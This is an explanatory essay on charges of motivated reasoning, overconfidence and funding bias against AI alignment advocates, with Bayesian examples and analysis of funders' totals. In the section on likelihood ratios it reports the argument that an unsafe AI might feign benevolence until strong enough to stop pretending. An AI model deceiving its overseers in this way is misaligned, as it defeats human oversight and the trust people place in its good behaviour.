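# Motivated reasoning, fundraising and credibility in the case for AI alignment research

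## The community, its charities and the case they put to donors

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Many of the people who started the field think a very capable AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and they have asked donors to pay for research that might prevent it. Since about 2010, critics, many of them friendly to the cause, have objected that these advocates claim more confidence than is justified, frame the danger to attract donations, and reason toward conclusions they profit from. The dispute began over a charity that spent about half a million dollars a year and now involves an adviser to the US president and more than a billion dollars of philanthropy.

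### The people and the money

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs whose readers wanted to reason better, mostly by using probability theory and the psychology of bias. Its main forum is LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. His essays on reasoning, the Sequences, gave the community much of its vocabulary, and many members came to share his worry about AI.

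Yudkowsky's charity long predates his forum. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 2000 and gives its first mission as building safe advanced AI, which could do enormous good. By 2010 the Institute described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

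Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to tell donors which charities do the most good for the money. Some of its followers kept asking about the Institute, and in June 2010 Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

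Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, got its name in 2011 and overlaps heavily with the rationalists. In the same year, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The field's main source of money therefore grew out of GiveWell, the evaluator that turned the Institute down. GiveWell staff and MIRI had kept talking, and Open Philanthropy listed their informal discussions among the things that had informed its view of the risk.

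The same circle has ties to the companies that build AI. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic who knew several of the people involved, writes that the investor Peter Thiel gave money to the Institute, met the founder of the AI company DeepMind at an Institute event and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another of the Institute's donors, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

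The Institute took in $631,794 in 2009, according to Karnofsky's notes on a February 2011 interview with its staff. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that this funder alone is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work this year.

### The argument in five steps

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the Institute's case in a few pages. Its argument can be divided into four premises and a conclusion, though the paper does not number them. A donor in 2010 could check some of these against evidence but had to accept others on argument alone.

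1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most mental work at least as well as people, is possible within decades. The paper put this cautiously. Nobody knew how to build such a thing, so nobody could have much confidence that it would arrive in the next few decades, but nobody could rule it out either. A donor could check part of this: progress in algorithms, hardware and research spending was on the record, and so were the failed forecasts that go back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. No observation could fix the date.

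2. It will pursue goals. The paper borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that many AIs will converge on a tendency to maximise something. It added that AIs which developed under evolutionary pressure would favour their own reproduction. In 2010 a donor could check this only for narrow programs. An engineer could open up Deep Blue, the chess computer, and see that it searched for winning positions. Nobody had a general AI to open up.

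3. It will be powerful enough to get its way. Once an AI can do AI research it can improve itself, and two pressures then pull against each other: every improvement makes the AI better at finding more, while the easiest improvements get used up first. The paper expected the first pressure to win. Cheap hardware might be lying ready to run many fast copies, and humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, are probably nowhere near the ceiling of intelligence. The hardware trend was visible in 2010. The speed of self-improvement was not, and the paper itself called it hard to estimate.

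4. Most goals are bad for people. This step needs no malice. People need energy and materials to live, and an AI with almost any large aim could find other uses for them; the paper imagined one that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. A donor could not check this at all in 2010. It is a claim about the whole range of possible minds, and there were no examples to sample.

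5. Therefore research on safe goals is urgent, neglected and worth funding. The paper wanted early work whose benefits would compound, above all the theory of AIs that keep their goals stable while they rewrite their own code. Neglect was the easiest thing in the whole argument to verify, because one could count the people and the money. Even some years later GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* found only a few fairly small institutes at work, besides a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for new research. Whether another dollar would help was harder to say, though a donor could at least ask. When Karnofsky did, in February 2011, the Institute's staff told him they had no immediate plans for more funding.

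A person can accept the four premises and still reject the conclusion, and Karnofsky came close to doing so. He told the Institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with unfriendly goals could threaten human survival, but he doubted that their particular work would help. Much of the early dispute was about whether the danger from AI was a good reason to give to a particular charity.

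The argument has also changed since 2010, and the disagreement over when advanced AI will arrive now has much more to do with things people can observe. In 2010 the Institute suspected that AI would need new insight. Landau-Taylor's list of what advocates must now believe includes the premises that current research methods can produce a superintelligence and that chatbots are a major step toward one. He rates the premises on his list anywhere from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and cites rapid progress in what AI systems can do.

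### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

The rationalists argue in terms of probability, and their critics often reply in the same terms. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A prior is their credence before they see a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a driver wonders whether her brake pads are worn. One in ten cars of this age has worn pads, so her prior is 10%. Then the brakes squeal. Worn pads squeal 80% of the time and good pads 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is four. Among a hundred such cars, eight of the ten with worn pads would squeal, as would 18 of the 90 with good pads. Eight of the 26 squealing cars have worn pads, so her credence should rise to about 31%. The calculation is shorter in odds, because multiplying the prior odds of one to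 nine by four gives four to nine.

The squeal is decent evidence that the pads are worn, but they are probably still fine because the prior probability of worn pads was low. If good and worn pads squealed equally often, the likelihood ratio would be one, and the noise should not have changed her estimate.

Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending. If they are right, a dangerous AI is nearly as likely to behave well as a safe one, so good behaviour should reassure people very little. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also takes away one of the most natural replies a sceptic could make, which is to point to an AI's good behaviour.

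Karnofsky raised a broader version of this worry in an August 2010 comment under the GiveWell post. He complained that most arguments for giving to prevent human extinction seemed "non-contingent", meaning they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff. An argument that would sound just as good if its conclusion were false has a likelihood ratio of about one, so hearing it should change a listener's beliefs very little. The complaint can go too far, since a valid argument from very general truths also sounds the same every year. But a recommendation to fund particular people for a particular project ought to depend on facts about those people and that project.

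### Three complaints

Critics have made many charges against the advocates since 2010, but most are versions of the same three. People often treat these as one charge, although each requires different evidence.

One objection is that the advocates are biased. They may want the conclusion to be true, or gain when others accept it, and either can distort their reasoning without their noticing. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counts more than $1 billion given by a small circle of effective altruist (EA) donors to groups that study or fight the risk from AI. Such a figure shows who funded the groups, but not that the money changed anyone's mind, because donors also seek out people who already agree with them.

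Another complaint is that campaigners use manipulative methods, even if they are sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that spread very widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, called the episode part of an organised campaign by a network Coxon had belonged to before he worked at any AI company. Goertzel also allowed that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

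The remaining complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that the advocates are surer than their evidence allows. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the tacit assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on extinction risk from AI. According to the summary in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), they found claims that were bold "yet often unsubstantiated". They studied scholarly papers, not fundraising letters, so the finding bears on the wider case more than on any one charity.

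How well the charge of overconfidence fits MIRI in 2010 depends on which texts one reads. In the web version of its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI declined to forecast any particular date and said it was not trying to predict whether things would go well or badly. Critics on LessWrong that year were mostly responding to Yudkowsky's own posts and comments, where they found far more certainty. MIRI's official position later hardened, and by 2023 or 2024 it had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development.

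Whether the three complaints are true does not settle whether the danger is real. A man who sells flood insurance can live below a cracked dam. Someone who gives 95% odds of extinction when the evidence supports 20% is badly overconfident, but a 20% chance would still be an emergency. Unpaid, scrupulous people who hedge carefully also sometimes warn of things that never happen. Landau-Taylor, a critic of the movement, likens its followers to early Christians and Marxists who expected the end within their lifetimes, but he grants that such patterns "do not directly bear on" whether the prediction is true.

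The complaints matter most to readers who cannot check the argument themselves. In 2010 that was nearly everyone, because people could test few of the premises by observation. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong post that drew more than 500 comments, XiXiDu (2010) asked bluntly whether he was supposed to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky". Readers in that position have to judge the speaker as well as the argument, so bias, manner and overconfidence are all relevant to how much the speaker's word should change their beliefs.

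### The dispute in dates

- 2010: XiXiDu asks why outsiders should believe the Institute, and multifoliaterose (2010), in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, criticises its public manner (the author partly withdrew the criticism in 2014).
- 2012: Karnofsky publishes a long critique of the Institute.
- 2019: Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues in *The AI Timelines Scam* that forecasts of early AGI serve the interests of the people who make them.
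- 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, warns of a "risk of extinction" from AI, and the warning reaches the European Parliament.
- 2025: Sacks calls public distrust of AI manufactured.
- 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the odds of extinction become a subject for lawmakers, investors and the general public.

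## What a charge of motivated reasoning says and how much it should lower belief

Critics who call the advocates biased are usually accusing them of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning skewed toward a conclusion the reasoner wants. The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of psychological experiments. Kunda defined a motive as any wish about the outcome of reasoning, which includes wanting the right answer, whatever it is, as well as wanting a particular answer.

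In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They are biased in how they gather material for that case. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, remembers her good marks more easily than her bad ones, and may work out a theory of why her character suits academic life. She also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion, but they don't come to mind, so she feels she has been fair.

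Sincerity is a poor defence against a charge of motivated reasoning, because the reasoner cannot feel the bias at work. But Kunda thought people often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong. Wishes distort beliefs most where evidence is thin and a clever person can make a respectable case for either side. Much of the argument about AGI in 2010 was like that, for believers and sceptics alike.

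Kunda described experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people gave less undue weight to the information they heard first if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their views to others. Those who learned this only afterwards did no better than people who did not expect to justify their views. An advocate who meets serious critics only after years of commitment may therefore benefit little from having to answer them.

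The motive need not be money. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. He may resist the news because he would miss coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how he sees himself. They think identity best predicts how strong the effect will be, though they want more research. If they are right, a researcher whose friends, reputation and sense of purpose all come from preventing an AI catastrophe could be badly biased even on a tiny salary. So could an engineer who has spent twenty years trying to build AGI and sees it as a gift to the world.

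### Interest, lying, motive and error

Suppose a roofer looks at a house and tells the owner that the roof needs replacing when it is sound. He had a conflict of interest because he stood to earn money from the new roof. The owner can establish that from the roofer's business card, without knowing what he was thinking.

Whether he lied depends on what he believed when he spoke. A note in his van recording a sound roof would settle it.

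Motivated reasoning is harder to catch. Perhaps the roofer saw rot in ambiguous stains because he wanted the job. The owner could test this by showing him photographs of similar roofs that another firm is going to repair and checking whether he finds less rot in those. If he simply made a mistake, he would misread the photographs just as badly. He would also pass rotten roofs about as often as he condemned sound ones, unless his training or his damp meter biased him in one direction.

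Psychologists had a lot of trouble distinguishing motivated reasoning from honest errors that lean one way. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people who reach flattering conclusions might just find them plausible, given what they already believed. A student with a record of good marks, for example, has reason to expect more of them. The critics could explain all the supposed demonstrations of motivated reasoning this way. In an experiment published in 1987, Kunda addressed the problem by comparing people who had something at stake with people who did not. She gave them an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine. Among the women, the gap appeared only when the article described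 the danger as serious.

It would be hard to run so clean a test on people who have spent years thinking about AI. Even for laboratory work, Hutmacher and colleagues list how to recognise motivated reasoning as one of three unsettled questions. Outside the laboratory, an accuser has to rely on weaker signs, such as the accused demanding far more of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence, or repeatedly replacing their arguments while keeping the same conclusion. These signs can have innocent explanations too, since it is reasonable to be suspicious of evidence that contradicts much other evidence. But the accuser should be able to point to some sign of this kind, because showing that the accused had something to gain establishes only a conflict of interest.

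### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor made this kind of charge against forecasts of early AGI. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within twenty years. It kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

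She then described the pressures that could produce such forecasts. Predictions that a technology is close attract funding, because backers would rather pay for something that might work in ten years than in fifty. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later made the project one of its largest research programmes, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

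Fear of rivals attracts funding too. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers by running logic programs on many processors in parallel. The project alarmed American companies into forming a research consortium and helped the Pentagon justify a large AI programme. The Japanese project then missed many of its goals. Taylor compared the scare to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that the US Air Force used to argue for more weapons. A race also makes secrecy sound responsible, because nobody wants to help a competitor, and outsiders cannot check reasons that are kept secret.

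Taylor also argued that critics suffer for speaking up. She looked at AI researchers' replies on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who kept pointing out the limits of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. In her view, their objections did little to show that he was wrong. This was the weakest part of her evidence. One of the researchers replied that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and she apologised and linked to his explanation. Another reader thought the researchers really resented Marcus because he seemed to be claiming credit for ideas that others already held.

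Taylor claimed that social and financial pressures distort AGI forecasts, mostly toward early dates, and that the public was being duped. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. But she accepted that deep learning was a major advance that might change the world within twenty years, and that AGI mattered in the long run. She was not certain that AGI was more than twenty years away. She also wrote that people with technical expertise should still judge the technical arguments on their merits, and that most of the people involved were not consciously lying.

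Her examples support a charge of conflict of interest quite well, because people who forecast early success do stand to gain money and attention. The examples are much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. The failure of the Human Brain Project shows that Markram's forecast was wrong, but not whether he lied, fooled himself or made an ordinary mistake about a very hard problem.

### The replies

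Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was conflating the accusation that people lie with the accusation that they honestly report unconsciously biased reasoning. He said she would be right to take offence if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased, like everybody else. In a later essay, *Against Lie Inflation*, he argued that if biased reasoning counts as lying, nearly everyone is a liar, and the word no longer helps identify people who deceive on purpose.

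Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, who paid earlier investors with later investors' money. She did not know how conscious he was of lying, but he ran the scheme either way, and she thought such schemes often work because the people inside them keep themselves unaware of what they are doing. She was right that the victims lose the same money, but the distinction between lying and motivated reasoning still matters to a reader deciding what else to believe. A liar may invent facts, while a motivated reasoner will often report true facts and weigh them badly, so a reader can keep the facts and redo the weighing.

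Alexander's other main objection was that Taylor had looked at only one side. He argued that an essay listing reasons why Americans might be biased toward the Democratic Party would be a poor analysis if it didn't ask whether similar biases helped the Republicans. He suspected that she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward late dates. Another reader said that many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after broken promises, and feared another, so distant dates sounded scientific to them and early ones sounded like hype. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable voicing, which would have produced some data on both pressures.

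Taylor granted that researchers feel pulled toward mainstream opinion, but she did not think she could have written an equally good essay about bias toward late dates without lying. Lawyers can argue for anything, she said, but courts still hear the cases and find that some are stronger. However, a court hears both sides, and her essay presented only one.

Alexander had also pointed out that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, so business optimism did not explain their views. Sarah Constantin, a writer with a background in mathematics and machine learning, replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than companies to call a technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice. She argued that a think tank advertises itself well by saying that a new technology has great promise and great risks, and that society needs experts to guide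 it through them. Constantin added that this might still be true of AI.

Six years later, Constantin returned to the thread and wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about the practical impact of AI, and that the people who called it underrated in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Taylor agreed that she too had underestimated AI's progress, but she rejected Constantin's suggestion that exaggerated language had therefore been correct. She also kept one of her original disagreements. Many people around her in 2017 had expected an AI that would improve itself at runaway speed soon after reaching human level, and she still did not expect that before 2037.

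The incentives Taylor described in 2019 were real, and nobody in the thread refuted her account of them. But they could have existed whether AI progress was slow or fast, and it turned out to be fast. A reader who had treated her account as a forecast would have underestimated that progress.

Yudkowsky has since made the reverse charge, much as Alexander had predicted. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had used invalid reasoning to reach bad conclusions, expecting AGI too late and putting the risk of ruin too low. He also wrote that these conclusions had controlled funding. He was working from memory and invited readers to correct him. His main example was a 2020 report by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for AGI about thirty years away.

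Cotra's report is a good case for telling honest error from motivated reasoning. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when somebody could afford it. Critics have since blamed its late date on a single input, the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Cotra may simply have got that number wrong. Or social pressure may have pushed her toward a respectable date, in which case she would have adjusted another input to keep the date late if she had got this one right. One test is how the forecast changed when better information came in. In 2022 Cotra moved her median about ten years earlier, which fits honest error somewhat better but doesn't rule out social pressure, since early dates had also become more respectable by then.

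### How much a biased warning is worth

A reader who suspects a speaker of bias still has to decide how much to lower their belief in what the speaker says. Probability theory gives a fairly clear answer, at least when the speaker's word is the reader's only evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A neutral assessor has an 80% chance of warning about it if it is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If the assessor gives a warning, the reader's estimate should rise to about 31%.

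Now suppose the speaker is an advocate who wants people to worry. She warns 95% of the time if the danger is real and 76% of the time if it is not. Out of a thousand dangers that look as plausible as this one, 100 are real and 900 are not. She warns about 95 of the real ones and 684 of the others, so 95 of her 779 warnings are correct, or about 12%. Her warning therefore raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 12%. If she warned in every case, the estimate would stay at 10%.

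| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Credence after a warning | Credence if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assessor | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Advocate | 95% | 76% | 12% | 2% |
| Someone who always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% | (never happens) |

However biased the speaker is, her warning never lowers the reader's estimate below 10%. It would do so only if she warned more often about false dangers than about real ones, and wanting people to worry gives her no reason to do that. A speaker's motive can make her testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Alexander made this point to Taylor with the rationalist saying that reversed stupidity is not intelligence. Learning that technology executives believe in early AGI for bad reasons removes a reason to expect it soon, but doesn't give a reason to expect it late.

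An accusation of bias can greatly weaken a warning, even if it is unproven and the reader only half believes it. Suppose the reader took the speaker for a neutral assessor, and a critic then persuades him that there is an even chance she would warn whether or not the danger is real. Averaged over the two possibilities, she would warn 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not. The reader's credence after her warning then falls from 31% to about 14%, so the warning loses most of its value as evidence.

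Readers may learn more from the occasions when advocates speak against their own side than from all the occasions when they speak for it. The last column of the table shows that credence drops to about 2% when a person who always worries about new technologies is not worried about one. Readers should also take notice when a committed sceptic becomes alarmed.

### When the advocate gives reasons

Advocates usually support their claims with arguments and facts that a reader can check. Even if the facts are true, they may be filtered evidence, meaning evidence that somebody has selected because it favours a conclusion. Constantin described this method when she sorted AI professionals by how they handled hype. She thought the smartest course for a real expert is to say only true things and persuade through emphasis and selection.

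Yudkowsky wrote about this in 2007, in *The Bottom Line*. Someone is auctioning two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and the boxes carry signs that are weakly related to which one it is. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the foot of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond and then fills the space above with the best reasons he can find. Those reasons can't affect the conclusion, because he has already written it. The fee determined it, and he would have argued for the other box if its owner had paid more. An honest investigator writes down all the signs first and adds the last line after weighing them, but a buyer might see little difference between her sheet and the arguer's.

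Yudkowsky wanted readers to use this mainly to notice when they were writing their own conclusions before their arguments, rather than to attack other people.

A companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to show how much depends on how someone selected the facts. The coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

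If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the three heads make the odds eight to one that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker's rule was to report every head and leave out every tail, the other seven flips were tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so the odds are sixteen to one that it favours tails. The same true report should therefore lead the listener to opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

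An advocate's motive can help produce evidence against her claim. If she has searched hard for support, would have found it if it existed, and has presented everything she found, then a weak case suggests that there is no stronger one. For example, if a defence lawyer with a large budget calls only the defendant's mother as a witness, the jury has some reason to think that no better witness exists. The inference needs all three conditions. A weak argument from a careless enthusiast in a comment thread is very little evidence against the claim, because a better argument may exist elsewhere.

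In his 1981 paper *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful result. He showed that an audience can force a self-interested speaker to reveal everything, provided it assumes the worst about whatever the speaker leaves out. Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a grade from one to five, which the seller can hide but not forge. If buyers treated a hidden certificate as an average three, sellers with fours and fives would show theirs. A hidden certificate would then mean a grade between one and three, two on average, so sellers with threes would show theirs too. Sellers with twos would then show theirs for the same reason. Only sellers with ones would have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, so buyers could infer that a hidden certificate was a one.

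The result depends on demanding conditions. Buyers must know that the certificate exists, be able to check it, and know which way the seller wants to push them, and the seller must lose nothing by showing it. The organisation in Taylor's essay does not meet at least two of these conditions. Outsiders did not know what evidence it had, and it said that disclosure would be dangerous, so its silence could have meant strong evidence or none.

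One of Taylor's readers defended that kind of silence with the example of a physicist who had private reasons to think a nuclear bomb was possible and would have done harm by discussing them in public. This is a fair point, but outsiders would still have only the physicist's word, so the arithmetic in the table would still apply. As a partial solution, another reader suggested that a forecaster could publish her probabilities, say roughly what share of her reasoning she has to keep private, and explain the rest. Readers could then at least see how much they were taking on trust.

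### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a genetic fallacy when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source for a theory of molecules, but chemists were right to accept the ring structure because they could test it.

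It is sometimes fair to object to a claim because of where it came from. If Kekulé's dream had been the only reason to believe that benzene is a ring, pointing out that it was a dream would have been a good objection. The source matters when the listener's reason for believing the claim depends on the speaker. Anyone can examine the argument that most goals would make a powerful AI dangerous, and it is equally good or bad whoever pays the person making it. But a laboratory's assurance that it has seen frightening results it cannot publish is only as credible as the laboratory.

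Much of the case for AI risk combines argument with testimony. Readers can inspect the steps of the argument, but most rely on the author to say how probable each one is and to leave nothing important out. Suspected bias is a good reason to trust the author's probability estimates less and to look for omissions, but not to skip the argument.

The same care applies to the accusers, because a charge of motivated reasoning can itself be motivated reasoning. A critic who has staked his reputation on AI being overrated, or who builds AI for a living, also has a conclusion he would like to reach.

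### Why believers write the better essays

A reader who looks for the missing arguments faces a further difficulty, which one sceptic of AI risk, writing for effective altruists, called a motivation gap. People who think AI may kill everyone have a powerful reason to say so and to say it well, so they set up organisations, prepare answers to common objections and make polished videos. Those who think the danger is negligible have no such reason, and they read an article or two, remain unconvinced and turn to other concerns.

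The sceptic imagined a bright school-leaver named Emily who comes across the case for AI risk and conscientiously looks for the other side. Among the believers she finds full-time researchers with careful arguments and friendly local meetings. Against them she finds some angry articles and a forum devoted to mockery. When she takes the best objections back to the believers, they have an answer to every one. She concludes that the danger is real and that its critics are fools. But she would probably have found much the same if the danger were imaginary, because few sceptics bother to write, and those who do often have a reason other than disagreement, such as anger, political loyalty, dislike of a particular person, or the fun of mocking people who are wrong.

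The effect could be large. Suppose a thousand well-informed people consider the argument, and only 100 find it convincing. Half of those 100 feel obliged to write about it, while only one in a hundred of the other 900 makes the effort. A reader then finds 50 essays in favour and nine against, although 90% of the people who considered the argument rejected it.

The gap does not show that the sceptics are right. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than the people who were unconcerned, and the scientists were correct. The more worried side also doesn't always have more advocates. People who deny climate change are well organised and well funded, because climate policies threaten a large industry and have become a party-political issue. The sceptic expected something similar to happen with AI once regulation began to cost companies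 money. The sceptic also conceded that the gap does not explain why effective altruists settled on AI rather than some other catastrophe.

One reader doubted that motivation explained the difference in quality. This reader argued that good work on either side comes from people who care about getting things right, that much of the early writing on AI risk lost its authors money and standing, and that paying a writer of spiteful articles would not make him a careful scholar. Others answered that a careful person also has to think the subject worth months of work, and people who consider AI risk a mistake seldom do. That seems right to me as an explanation of who writes, but it doesn't settle how much better the sceptics' case would look if they did that work.

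A reader can partly correct for the gap. The sceptic suggested imagining how strong the weaker-looking side would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates, and picking the real arguments out of hostile articles. Paying capable people to study the question, without first asking what they think of it, also helps. Effective altruists value criticism from within the movement, which is more polite and easier to follow, but people who reject the movement's main assumptions tend to leave or never join.

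The sceptic's last complaint was that effective altruists gave hostile criticism more attention than careful criticism, which encouraged critics who wanted to be read to be rude. The philosopher David Thorstad's careful academic paper against the idea that AI will improve itself at runaway speed drew modest approval and a few comments. At about the same time, a hostile magazine article about the movement drew a great deal of discussion and several long replies.

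## What the sources of money can and cannot show

People who call AI safety a bought cause usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A few donors pay for most of the work on the danger from AI.
2. The people who receive the money depend on others believing in the danger.
3. That dependence shapes what they say.
4. Their warnings therefore deserve little weight.

Anyone with some patience can check the first premise, because the largest funders publish many of their grants. The third is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the recipients would have said if someone else had paid them.

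### Counting the money

The funding totals compiled by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose figures David Sacks used, have grown quickly. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's panic about AI, she traced half a billion dollars of effective altruist money since 2014. By late 2025 her total had passed $1 billion. Her October 2026 map comes to about $2.9 billion, including about $2.0 billion from Coefficient Giving.

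The latest total combines grants already paid, transfers between funders and projections of future giving. Transfers can inflate a total. If a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which passes it on to a laboratory, adding both payments gives $20 million for $10 million of research. Projections can be wrong in either direction. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Later in the year it was on course to give more than $1 billion.

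Berger's letter also gives firmer numbers. In 2025, Coefficient spent $157 million on technical AI safety, meaning research on the systems themselves, up from $46 million in 2024. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, which include global health, housing and farm animal welfare.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure. The New York Post reported the group's claim that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog commentary on the article, calls the presentation deceptive. According to the extract in the commentary, the group counted $611 million in donations to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

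Much of what Coefficient gives has nothing to do with AI. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes the funder's commitments of $4.5 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. A funding total that included commitments like these would wrongly count malaria work as propaganda about AI.

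| Total | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | Effective altruist money for the field since 2014 |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Money from a small circle of donors to study or reduce the risk |
| About $2.9 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants, transfers and projections |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project, 2026 | Spending by a network around Coefficient, about a tenth of it on candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations |
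| $157 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own technical AI safety grants in 2025 |

The first premise still holds after these corrections. Coefficient's public grants for AI safety came to roughly $400 million in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. An organisation that Coefficient turns down has few other places to ask for a large grant.

Such concentration is common when a cause is new, because some donor has to fund it first. Berger recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risk when Coefficient began funding the field in 2015. Other donors may have stayed away because the danger was imaginary or because it was unfamiliar, and readers can't tell which from the size of one donor's share.

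### Who gains if people believe the warning

People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably lose their jobs if donors stopped believing in the risk. This financial stake has also grown. Coefficient's first grant to the training programme now called MATS was $250,000 in 2019. The programme's first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A bright graduate can now make a career of the subject, which was hardly possible in 2010.

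The argument that AI is dangerous is older than careers in AI safety. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were making it when their Institute took in about as much money in a year as a busy restaurant. Money may explain why so many people work on AI safety today, but it doesn't explain well why anyone started.

Assessing people's financial motives also requires asking what they could earn elsewhere, as well as what they would lose if they stopped warning about AI. Berger complains that Coefficient Giving competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety, and that it does not intend to match that pay. Greed would give those candidates a reason to leave the charities, but not necessarily to stop worrying about AI, since safety jobs at companies also depend on someone thinking that safety is a problem.

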